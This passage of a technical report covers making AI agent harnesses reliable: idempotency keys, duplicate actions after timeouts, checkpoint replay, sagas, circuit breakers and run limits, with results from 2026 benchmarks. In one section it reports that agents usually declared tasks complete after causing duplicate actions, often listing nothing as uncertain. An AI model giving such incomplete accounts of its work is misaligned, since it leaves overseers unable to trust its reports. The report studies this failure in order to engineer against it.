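Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describes two limits to this protection in version 1 of its interface. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours, and a retry after it has deleted the key can make a second charge. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, the harness should stop retrying and look the charge up. Stripe also saves server errors, so if the first attempt returned a "500" error (a failure inside the service), every retry with that key returns the same error, even if the charge went through. The key still prevents a double charge, but the harness has to find out separately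 whether the customer has paid. Version 2 instead tries to finish failed work when it receives a retry.

A key also works only within the service that stores it. If a charge times out at one payment company and the harness sends it to a backup company, the backup has no record of the key and will charge the card even if the first company already did.

### How often agents act twice

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle unclear outcomes. Li built LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services for billing, email, support tickets, social media posts, databases and software deployment. The agents did routine jobs such as charging customers and announcing releases, and each instruction ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once. The test software introduced a fault at a chosen request, then counted effects in a ledger that the agents could not see. The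 study covered 25,930 runs with nine models. Most runs used a simple agent loop, and the rest used three production harnesses.

These are the shares of runs in which an action happened more than once, for the six strongest models Li tested and two weaker ones. The ninth model did not complete its full set of runs.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the acknowledgement got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
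| The action succeeded, but the service returned a 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| The request timed out and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well on lost acknowledgements because they usually checked whether the action had happened before repeating it. This check failed when the request was still in flight. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 posted a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement and posted it again. The original post then appeared, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, and the agent reported the job complete.

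Waiting before the check did not help the agents because they did not wait long enough. For example, an email can take up to two minutes to appear in LIMBO's folder of sent emails. If it goes out 90 seconds after the request, it may not appear until 210 seconds after the request, so an agent that waits two minutes can still find nothing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request caused a duplicate.

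When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only a key on the original request can prevent the duplicate. All six frontier models had rates of 74% or 75% for this fault, so the figure mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's tools accepted keys or were already idempotent. These percentages don't show how often agents duplicate actions in normal use, because Li introduced the faults deliberately.

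Agents were sometimes safer when they could not check whether an action had gone through. Frontier models duplicated 28% of actions that accepted no idempotency key but could be checked immediately, and only 13% of those they could not check at all. When they could not check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened.

The low rate for lost acknowledgements also depended partly on the instructions. When Li removed the sentence asking the models to perform each action exactly once, the duplicate rate on faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, while the frontier models rose from 4% to 7%.

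### Why checking cannot guarantee a single effect

Li proves that even careful checking cannot solve the problem of late requests. Suppose the request to send the confirmation email for invoice 1047 times out, and the mail service does not accept idempotency keys. The network may have lost the request for good, or the request may be sitting in a queue and the email will go out later.

1. Assume that the harness follows some rule that always gets the email sent within a time T of the timeout when the request is lost.
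2. In the world where the request is lost, the only way to get the email sent is to send it again, so the harness must do this within T.
3. Suppose that in the other world the original email goes out after a delay longer than T + λ, where λ is how far the sent folder lags behind.
4. Until the harness resends, everything it can observe is the same in both worlds. It therefore resends in both.
5. In the second world, the original email then goes out as well, and the customer gets two.

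If the rule always finishes within 10 minutes and the folder lags by 2 minutes, any delay of more than 12 minutes produces a duplicate. A more capable model would not help, because the information it needs does not exist yet when it has to decide.

Li's other proposition is that keys are enough to make an action happen exactly once. It assumes that the service acts on each key at most once and answers a repeat with the original outcome, and that the harness resends with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The action then happens at least once, because the harness keeps trying, and at most once, because every copy carries the same key, including copies still in flight and copies the network delivers twice. The proof requires the first request to carry the key and the service to remember it for as long as copies may arrive. Stripe promises to remember keys for only a day.

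### Waiting compared with keys

Without keys, the harness can avoid duplicates by giving up the guarantee that the job gets done, for example by asking a clerk what to do. If it knows the longest time Δ that a request can stay in flight, it can instead wait for Δ + λ after sending the request, check whether the action has happened, and resend only if it has not.

Li tested waiting with four models, first when every late request took effect after 90 seconds and then when the delay varied between 40 seconds and 2 hours. The table shows how often the job was done with no duplicates:

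| Policy | 90-second delay | Varying delay | Average simulated time with varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every tool accepts keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Every tool accepts keys and the harness adds them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

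Waiting worked better than keys when the delay was short and known, but few services publish a limit on their delay. When the delay varied, even waiting an hour left more duplicates than using keys did. The exact figures for the varying delay depend on the distribution Li chose.

Across a wider set of faults, letting every tool accept an idempotency key cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without further prompting. In the original set-up, only two of the eleven tool actions that needed a key accepted one, so a firm whose services already accept keys would gain less.

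### What a harness can add

Replacing the harness made little difference in LIMBO. With the same models, duplicates occurred in 26% of runs with the simple loop and in 27% to 30% with GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. But automatic retries in the client software cut the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated the action before the model could check. Automatic retries are suitable for reading data and for actions that carry a key, but a harness should switch them off for everything else.

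*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper around each tool. After an unclear result, this layer of code checks the outside system and retries only if the action has not happened. In 300 runs with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks, the wrapper reduced duplicate actions at every fault level. When faults were most frequent, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The test setup favors the wrapper, because the researchers told the agent that lacked it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

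A smaller test in the same paper separated the effect of checking from that of retrying. Agents that checked but never retried caused duplicates in about 20% of runs and completed about 80% of the tasks. Agents that could retry after checking caused duplicates in about 28% of runs and completed about 72% of the tasks. These differences are too small to show that retrying was harmful, but most of the improvement evidently came from checking.

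Models that already check gain little from such a wrapper. When Li added a version of it to four recent models, the share of runs that performed every action exactly once changed by at most three percentage points for any model. A more elaborate safeguard increased GPT-6 Sol's late-request duplicates from 50% to 71%. It included a message that the harness would check before any identical retry, and GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator less often and retried more. But the harness's check could not detect requests in flight either.

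The agents' own reports rarely revealed a duplicate. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs contained one. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of those runs, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. The harness should therefore record every unclear outcome itself and include it in the report.

### Whether models reuse the right key

Agents may misuse keys even when a tool accepts them. Li examined 490 cases in which an agent repeated a late request to such a tool. In 432 of them, the agent reused the original key, and no duplicates resulted. In 56, the first request had carried no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. Adding a key to the second request does not help in this situation, because the service has no earlier key to match it with. In the other two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led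 to a duplicate.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that a few words in the prompt can make a model abandon a valid key. The agents faced a single decision after a request to create something, such as a software release, had timed out and a lookup had not found the result. The prompt gave the original request's key and explained that reusing it was safe, but that a lookup could miss a pending request. Some versions of the prompt also contained a key that did not belong to the request, and the researchers varied how they described it.

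OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made these choices, with 40 decisions per version:

| Description of the extra key | Reused the valid key | Retried with the wrong key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The word "recovery" may have suggested that the extra key was meant for this situation. Three similar phrases had much the same effect. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with those phrases and in 113 of 120 with three neutral ones. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reused the valid key every time in the original four versions. The weakness therefore seems specific to Luna, which the researchers ran with reasoning switched off. The study used only four simulated tasks.

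Liu and colleagues also distinguish between whether a retry was justified and whether it worked. They count a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or the agent has proof that the original request ended without effect and cannot take effect later. Some of Luna's retries with the wrong key would have been harmless if the original request had failed, so a test that counted duplicates only in that case would have recorded them as successes.

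To avoid depending on the model's choice, a harness can create the key before the first request, save it, and attach it to every attempt, replacing any key the model supplies. Li recommends this and suggests not telling the model that keys are attached, given how GPT-6 Sol reacted to the promise of a check.

### When the model rephrases the request

Conventional software usually sends the same bytes when it retries a request, so engineers can calculate the idempotency key from the contents. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends the same method for agents. The harness computes a hash of the workflow identifier, task type and request body together. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the input changes. The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls* also hashes the contents, but includes a time period, so an identical retry gets a new key if it falls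 in the next period.

This works if the harness saves the request and resends it unchanged, but it fails if the model writes the request again. Suppose the first confirmation email begins "Thank you for your payment" and the second begins "We have received your payment". Their hashes differ, so the mail service treats them as separate requests and sends both. Similarly, if the model charges $480 the first time and $400 the second, both charges go through and the customer pays $880.

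In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a related failure with an agent that made a bank transfer. The simulated bank recognised duplicates by a reference number that the agent generated. After the transfer, the researchers restored the agent to a state saved before the payment, as a harness might after a crash. In all ten trials, the agent generated a new reference number and paid again. In ten trials without restoring the agent, it never paid twice. Turning off sampling would not reliably prevent this, since small rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output.

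These agents did much worse than Li's because they had lost all record of the first transfer, while Li's agents could usually still see the key they had used. A harness should therefore store keys where they will survive if the agent loses its memory.

Hashing the contents can also cause the opposite error. If a customer owes two $50 deposits and the agent charges both in one run, the requests may be identical. The service would then treat the second as a repeat of the first and never collect that deposit. AWS had the same issue with customers who rent several identical computers, and it asks them to supply a different token for each one.

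### What identifies an intention

The key should identify what the firm intends to do, because the model may reword the same action or use identical wording for two different ones. tianpan.co's *exactly once was hard before your agent could retry itself* (2026) suggests basing the key on the step's place in the workflow. The harness would combine the workflow's identifier with the tool and the scope of the action, and ignore the model's text, so a rephrased email would keep its key.

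A step's position in the workflow identifies an action less reliably for an agent than for a fixed program, because the agent chooses its own steps. If the agent restarts and processes customers in a different order, the third charge may be for a different customer. Using the workflow's identifier also doesn't prevent a double charge if a clerk submits invoice 1047 twice by mistake, because tianpan.co treats identical requests from different workflows as separate intentions.

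Deriving the key from the invoice number avoids both problems, and Stripe similarly suggests using an identifier such as a shopping cart ID. A key such as "charge-invoice-1047" stays the same across rewordings, restarts and duplicate submissions. The firm has to decide when one invoice can have several charges. If the customer pays in two instalments, each one needs its own key. If the customer's card is declined and they supply another, the harness can use a new key, because the decline confirms that the first charge failed.

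Even with a stable key, a tool needs a rule for what to do when the details of the request change. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets the designer of each tool choose which fields determine the key. For the email, these could be the recipient and the invoice number. For the charge, including the amount in the key would allow a second charge whenever the model changed the amount. Leaving the amount out would make the tool return the receipt for the first charge, and the agent might not notice that the amounts differ.

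The harness can handle this by keeping the key separate from a check on the contents. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, allow a service to compare selected fields of a request with those of the original and reject the retry if they differ. For the billing agent, the rules could be:

| | Charge | Confirmation email |
|---|---|---|
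| What the key identifies | The charge for invoice 1047 | The payment confirmation for invoice 1047 |
| What must match the first request | Customer, currency and amount | Recipient and amount |
| What may differ | The description on the receipt | The wording |

If only the wording differs, the harness should discard the new version and resend the saved one. This also avoids errors from services such as Stripe, which compare all the details and reject the request if any have changed. If the amount differs, the harness should stop and find out what happened to the first request. If that request charged $400 and the customer owes $480, charging the remaining $80 is a new intention and needs a new key.

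Zheng and colleagues propose having a second model compare each new request with the log, so that engineers would not have to write these rules for every tool. The model would distinguish changes in reference numbers from changes in the amount or recipient. The researchers had not built this part of their design and acknowledge that the model could misclassify requests or that an attacker could deceive it. For payments, a short list of fields is easier to check and gives the same result every time.

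The service cannot make these decisions alone, because two identical requests may be a mistake or what the customer wants. The model has the context to tell which, but it may omit or change the key. It is therefore best for the harness to issue keys, using invoice numbers and other identifiers from the firm's records, though the service still has to enforce them. If the mail service does not accept keys, the firm has to choose between occasionally sending two confirmations and occasionally sending none. For a receipt, sending two is probably better.

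An idempotency key cannot correct a mistake in the first request. If the model misreads an invoice and the harness sends a charge for $400, every retry with the same key will either make the $400 charge or return its receipt.

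## Checkpoints, replay and compensating actions

An idempotency key helps only if the harness still has it. If the harness crashes halfway through invoice 1047, it loses everything in its memory, including its conversation with the model. Restarting a job with hundreds of steps from step 1 might waste hours of work, so engineers save the state of a run outside the process that executes it.

### What a checkpoint saves

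A checkpoint is saved state from which an interrupted run can continue. After a crash, a new process loads the latest checkpoint and carries on from there. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpointing systems for agents and grouped them by what they restore:

| Kind of checkpoint | What it restores | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | The conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | Files and running programs | LangGraph |
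| Workspace | Project files, sometimes with the conversation | Running programs and files elsewhere | Cline |
| Whole machine | Files, memory and running programs | Everything outside the machine | E2B |

Restoring a checkpoint does not undo effects outside the system. If the harness returns to a checkpoint from before step 4, its records contain no charge, but the customer has still paid. Parts of the system can also become inconsistent with each other. Cline, a coding agent, lets its user restore the files and keep the current conversation, so the agent may refer to edits that no longer exist.

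### Durable execution

Durable execution logs the result of every completed step. In the software that Ewen and colleagues sell, for example, a developer wraps each model call and tool call so that the runtime saves its result. After a crash, a durable-execution engine replays the program, which means running it again from the beginning but returning saved results instead of repeating the calls that produced them.

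Suppose the harness crashes after it has logged the payment receipt but before the model has written the email:

| Step | Saved result | What happens on replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3. The model asks for the invoice, reads it and requests a $480 charge | Yes | The engine returns the saved replies and invoice text |
| 4. The payment service charges the card | Yes | The engine returns the saved receipt and charges nothing |
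| 5. The model writes the email | No | The harness calls the model |
| 6–7. The mail service sends the email and the model reports completion | No | The harness makes both calls |

Agent frameworks do not always work this way. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five of them with simple programs that used no language model. When Khan killed a LangGraph process after it had saved a completed step, the new process ran that step again, contrary to LangGraph's documentation. LangGraph did not repeat completed steps after a planned pause for human approval. CrewAI repeated completed steps when it restored a run, although its documentation says the run continues "without re-running completed work". The developers of LlamaIndex Workflows warn users that code before a pause may run again. A firm that moves its billing agent between frameworks could therefore start charging customers twice without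 changing the agent's instructions.

Khan also had several LangGraph processes resume the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action that was waiting for approval. If two servers resume a run after a clerk approves the $480 charge, the customer may pay $960.

### Why model replies belong in the log

Replay assumes that the program makes the same decisions when it receives the same results. Suppose the harness logged only tool results and called the model again at step 3. This time the model might request $400, or look up the customer's record first. The next saved result, a receipt for $480, would not match the new request. The harness would have to stop, accept the wrong receipt or send a second charge.

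*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that established engines such as Temporal and AWS Step Functions rely on deterministic replay, but that text generation is not deterministic. Turning off sampling does not reliably make it so, and some frontier models do not allow sampling to be turned off, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026).

The solution is to save the model's reply just like a tool result. The model can then be as random as it likes, because replay never repeats a call that it has already answered. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions under which replay reconstructs the original run:

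1. The task, code and configuration have not changed.
2. The code between calls is deterministic.
3. The log contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. Before returning a saved result, the runtime checks that the new request matches the original one at that point.

Scheduling matters because parallel tool calls may finish in a different order during replay. Ewen and colleagues' software therefore needs extra code to support them.

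*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs and shows what happens when the log is incomplete. The recorder's replay mode returned saved model replies but sent tool calls to live systems. In ten replays, no program called a model, but only two finished. In a separate check, a replayed program tried to connect to a real computer on the network. A billing agent replayed this way could have charged a real card. A later paper on the recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), describes a mode that also returns saved tool results if the tools use MCP, a common connection standard.

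### A crash between the action and its log entry

The harness cannot charge a card and log the receipt at the same instant. If it crashes after the charge but before the log entry, the log has no record of the charge and replay sends it again. If it instead logs the charge as complete before sending it, a crash could leave a record of a payment that never happened. The harness should therefore log its intention before acting and the result afterwards, so that an intention without a result shows that the outcome is uncertain.

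In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested a runtime that works this way. Xu collected 96 model replies for 24 constructed scenarios in which an agent added an alert, updated a support ticket or changed the status of a case. The test software then interrupted these actions at chosen points and compared the runtime's log with a separate record of what happened in the target system.

The full design logged each intention and attached an idempotency key that the target checked. After a crash, it also looked in the target system to find out whether the action had happened, a step called reconciliation. Three simpler designs had none of these features. The results were the same on Windows and Linux:

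| Design | Repeated the action | Outcome ambiguous after a crash that followed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler designs | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full design without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full design | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, the idempotency key prevented duplicates, but the runtime could not determine whether the first attempt had worked. A billing agent in this situation would not charge the customer twice, but it could not safely send the confirmation.

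This result depends partly on Xu's runtime reporting an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending it. A service such as Stripe normally returns the saved receipt when a key is repeated, so resending the charge can show what happened. A separate lookup is needed when the service does not return the original result or has deleted the key. The lookup was also easier here than in Li's tests of late requests, because the action had already taken effect when the runtime checked.

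The log also matters. When Xu removed the logging of intentions and completions, the target still rejected duplicates, but all 170 actions in one comparison took effect without a completed entry in the log. Without this logging, the runtime recovered in 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full design.

On Linux, the full design completed 42 operations per second and the simplest one completed 319, a difference that would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for each model reply. The loss of availability could matter more, because the runtime did not mark an action as complete unless it could save evidence of it. When Xu made the evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. Xu ran everything on single machines with a target built to recognise keys, so the experiment shows what each safeguard does but not how often real services would need it.

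### A model that changed before the run resumed

A run may wait a week for a clerk's approval, and the provider may replace the model in the meantime. If the log contains the old model's replies, the new model only has to continue from the first unfinished step. For invoice 1047, the new model would write the email after reading the conversation in which the old model requested the charge.

Replay works only if the runtime can still find the model's saved replies. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each reply by a hash of the whole request, including the model's name and the tool descriptions. If the firm changes the model's name in its settings, the hashes no longer match. If a runtime then called the new model, that model would make every decision again, including how much to charge.

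The firm should therefore save the model version and settings with each run, and use them to look up the old replies even if the old model is no longer available. It can switch to the new model at the first step that has no saved reply. A mismatch for any other reason, such as a change in the harness's code, should stop the replay until someone checks which actions took effect.

Resending the old prompts cannot replace saved replies. The later *NovaFabric* paper states, "Re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment." *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that fixing the random seed does not ensure identical output from a remote model.

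### A saved context that contains the mistake

If the model misread the invoice as $400 at step 3, replay will restore that mistake too. Once an acceptance test detects it, the harness can let the agent continue from the current state, restart it from a clean context, or return it to a point just before the mistake.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on software engineering tasks. Its system saves the conversation and the project files at every model decision. A stuck agent can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a short note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and files from that point and adds the note.

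On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 solved 78.7% of tasks when it continued, 70.8% when it restarted with notes from earlier attempts, and 83.1% when it could rewind. On 82 longer tasks that the researchers assembled, it solved 62.2% when it continued and 87.8% when it could rewind, and restarting fell in between. Restarting removes the mistake but also discards good work. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini restarted 26 times, and each restart erased the repairs it had made to a software library.

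The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered on the longer tasks:

| What happened after an error | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The agent continued without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Files restored and note added, but the failed conversation kept | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation restored, but no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation restored and note added, but files left as they were | 43.9% |

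Keeping the failed conversation removed most of the benefit of rewinding, which supports Yang's advice to clear the context before a retry. But clearing the context without leaving a note was worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistake. Restoring the conversation but not the files gave the worst result, and this is what a framework-state checkpoint does when an agent edits files.

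These agents had unusually good feedback. After each submission on the longer tasks, the test software described the first requirement they had not met. An agent that doesn't know it has made a mistake has no reason to rewind. The system also restores only project files, so rewinding past a payment does not return the money and may lead the agent to pay again. Zheng and colleagues saw restored agents make such repeat payments. They also surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensured each outside action happened only once.

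### Sagas and compensating actions

A database can roll back unfinished work, discarding the changes before they become permanent and normally before other users see them. Once a payment company has charged a customer's card, however, a billing firm can only issue a refund. The refund is a compensating action, which is meant to reverse the effect of an action already committed. The customer may see both the charge and the refund on a statement, and may have been overdrawn in between.

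Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed compensation for database transactions that take so long that they hold up others. A saga divides the long transaction into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and lets other work run between them. The system guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions amend the part that did. If each Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ and the fourth step fails, the sequence is

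T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

Suppose the billing agent charges a customer for a repair, records the payment in the accounts and then finds that no technician is available. It would reverse the accounting entry and then refund the charge. The refund can time out like any other request, so it needs its own idempotency key. The saga also needs a signal that something went wrong, so a mistaken $400 charge that returns a normal receipt will not trigger a refund.

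*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. The system records dependencies between steps, so that when a flight is cancelled it can find the hotel booking that must also be cancelled. Separate validation agents check the work at critical points, so the saga can respond to wrong answers as well as to errors. Unlike a database transaction, the saga lets others see and act on partial results before it finishes.

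Someone still has to define the compensating actions. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which a model can write the undo call itself, but they acknowledge that this "gives no guarantees". To undo sending a Slack message, for example, the call must specify which message or how many messages to delete. Developers can instead supply tested pairs of actions and undo calls. The system can also use ordinary transactions for databases and the version-control program Git for files, both of which provide much stronger guarantees.

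The systems make different promises:

| System | What it promises | What the promise depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Completed steps are compensated if a later one fails | A working compensating action for every step |
| GoEX | Database changes and files can return to an earlier version | An open transaction, or files inside the tracked folder |
| AgentRewind | The conversation and project files return to the same point | No important effects outside the project folder |
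| Atomix | Irreversible actions wait until the whole group of steps is ready | Correct labels for each kind of action |

Few agent systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those systems can only correct their own stored facts, so even fewer can undo outside effects.

### Emails and other irreversible effects

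A firm can send a correction to an email, but the customer may already have acted on the original. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore treats compensation as weaker than prevention for irreversible payments and messages.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) prevents such effects by delaying them. The system carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. When the agent asks to send an email, the system holds it and tells the agent that it is queued. It sends the email only when the related steps have finished and no earlier work that could conflict with them is pending.

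The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had relied on outdated information. A saga sent 400 of them, and a checkpoint-and-replay design sent 200. Atomix and two other designs that held emails back sent none. Every design delivered all 500 valid emails. When the researchers gave Atomix the wrong label for email, it sent 300 invalid emails, so a person should check the labels for important tools.

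An agent cannot always hold an action. If it emails a customer a question, for example, it needs the answer before it can continue. If a job ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Atomix also does not guarantee that an action takes effect exactly once if there is a crash, so a crash just after the mail service accepts a message can leave the outcome uncertain.

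If the billing agent sends the confirmation email only after it has the receipt, it can avoid confirming a payment that never happened. If the mail service then fails, the harness should keep trying to deliver the email rather than refund the $480 charge. The charge was correct, and refunding it would only create more work for the firm and the customer.

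## Circuit breakers, run limits and fallback models

Suppose the mail service goes down for an hour while the firm processes 200 invoices. If the harness tries to send each confirmation email four times and waits 30 seconds for each reply, it will send 800 requests, and its parallel runs will wait for a combined total of more than six hours. Each run has to detect the outage separately. A circuit breaker avoids this by pooling the results of every run's requests.

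### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker is a switch in the caller that stops requests to a dependency after repeated failures and later tests whether it has recovered. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the idea. Nygard, in *Failure Comes in Flavors Part II*, gives the breaker three states:

| State | What happens to a request | What changes the state |
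|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | It fails at once without reaching the service | After a cooling-off period, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | It goes through as a trial | A success closes the breaker and a failure reopens it |

Fowler's sample code opens the breaker after five timeouts with no success in between. Hystrix, a library from Netflix, uses a failure rate. By default, according to Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*, Hystrix opens the breaker when more than half the requests in a ten-second window fail, if there are at least about 20. Fowler adds that some errors should not count. An expired card, for example, does not indicate whether the payment service is working.

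A retry limit caps only the attempts at one request, while a circuit breaker covers all requests to the service and blocks first attempts as well as retries.

A bulkhead divides resources into separate pools so that one failing service cannot use them all. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* explains that the name comes from the partitions in a ship's hull. If the harness can make 100 calls at a time and reserves 20 slots for the mail service, a hung mail service can tie up only those 20, leaving 80 for payments and model calls. This works even if nobody has noticed the failure, but some slots sit idle when the mail service is quiet.

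### Visible failures that predict the next one

Using a circuit breaker assumes that the caller can see failures and that recent failures predict the next one. Nygard supports the second assumption by observing that "faults cluster". A problem with a remote machine or the network tends to last minutes or hours, so another request sent immediately will probably fail too.

The first premise fails when a model returns a wrong answer with HTTP status 200, the code for success. If the model reads every total as the figure before tax, an ordinary breaker records only successful calls and stays closed.

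Software between the agent and the model can also cause silent failures. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five failures in gateways, which are programs that pass calls to several model providers. Three produced errors or timeouts, and two returned status 200, the code for success. In one of the silent failures, a model requested two tool calls in one reply and the gateway gave both the same index number, so the client joined their arguments into one invalid string. The error appeared only on the next turn, which led developers to suspect the network.

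Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe gateway failures are silent, but five entries are too few to establish this. Two came from their own tests and three from one gateway's bug reports. They found no report of a change in model behaviour that was documented well enough to include.

A breaker may not help even when a failure is visible. In another catalogued case, a gateway counted the requests in progress but did not subtract those that ended in a provider error. The count eventually reached its limit, and the gateway rejected every request from then on. This fault does not clear with time, so a breaker would open, but each trial request would fail until someone reset the counter.

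The second premise fails when the outcome depends on the request. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) describes a database that stores customers A to H on one machine and the rest on others. If the first machine is overloaded, a breaker around the whole database must either cut off customers whose requests would have worked or stay closed and do nothing. To avoid both outcomes, it would have to predict whether each call will succeed, and a client rarely knows enough about the service to do that.

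Language models have the same problem with difficult inputs. Suppose one supplier sends a batch of smudged invoices and the model misreads most of them. A breaker that counts these errors will open and block legible invoices too. The firm could keep a separate breaker for each supplier, but each breaker would then open or close based on fewer calls.

### Counting failed acceptance tests

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) recommends that breakers monitor the quality of outputs as well as status codes. In its fault-injection tests, a breaker that opened after five failures in 30 seconds reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4.

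For the billing agent, the breaker could count failed acceptance tests. But a healthy mail service almost never fails, while a healthy model fails some tests all the time. Suppose 20% of its outputs fail, independently of each other, and the breaker opens when at least 10 of 20 fail. The probability that this happens by chance is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σₖ₌₁₀²⁰ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0026.

About 2.6 in every 1,000 windows will therefore open the breaker when nothing has changed. A firm that makes 2,000 calls a day and checks them in separate windows of 20 should expect a false alarm about every four days. It will get more false alarms if the breaker checks the last 20 outputs after every call.

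A lower threshold detects real trouble sooner but raises more false alarms. The table compares three rules when the failure rate stays at 20% and when it doubles:

| The breaker opens at | Opens by chance at 20% | Opens when the rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 20 | 0.26% of windows | 24% of windows |
| 7 failures in 20 | 8.7% | 75% |
| 35 failures in 100 | 0.03% | 87% |

The longer window is better on both counts, but the agent may handle 100 invoices before the breaker opens. The breaker will also open too often under any of these rules if failures come in batches, as they would with the smudged invoices.

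A threshold based on a fixed number of failures is even riskier, because heavier traffic reaches it sooner at the same failure rate. With one call per second and a 20% failure rate, about 74% of 30-second windows contain at least five failures, so the rule from *Compound AI System Reliability* would keep the breaker open much of the time.

The half-open state needs adjusting too. With a single trial call, a healthy model fails the trial 20% of the time, and a model that has started failing half its calls passes it 50% of the time. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker closes only after several successes in a row and reopens after any failure. If five successes are required, the degraded model passes 3% of the time, but the healthy one passes only 33%. It would be better to send the model a small share of the traffic and compare its failure rate with the usual one.

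The firm should therefore use two breakers for its model. One can react within seconds to timeouts and server errors. The other should count rejected outputs over a longer period, and may only need to alert a person.

### Limits on a run

A circuit breaker will not stop an agent that keeps making successful calls without progressing. The billing agent might fetch the invoice, look up the customer, check the invoice again, and keep going until someone notices how much it has spent.

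Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops of this kind, where a model or tool could be called repeatedly with no effective limit. Their analysis tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The researchers didn't run the code, so they didn't observe whether any of these loops would run forever in practice.

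The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the total, but this is probably an undercount. The tool supported only eight frameworks, and the researchers found seven more cases when they reviewed alerts from two other methods. They also excluded agents that loop for reasons that aren't visible in the code.

Retries caused 17 of the 68 loops, the largest group. In an NVIDIA virtual assistant, when the model returned an empty reply, the harness added the message "Respond with a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. The conversation grew each time, so each call cost more than the last.

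Popular frameworks let developers set limits, but a limit has to cover the whole loop, including repeat attempts. Suppose the billing agent may take ten steps per attempt, and a checker sends rejected work back for another attempt. The step count restarts each time, so the agent can run forever unless the harness also limits the number of attempts.

A step limit is the simplest run limit, but it controls cost poorly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole conversation with each call, 50 steps use about 1.3 million prompt tokens and 100 steps use about 5 million. The harness therefore needs a separate spending limit. Before each call, it should check that the remaining budget covers the call's maximum cost, and agents working on the same job should share one budget.

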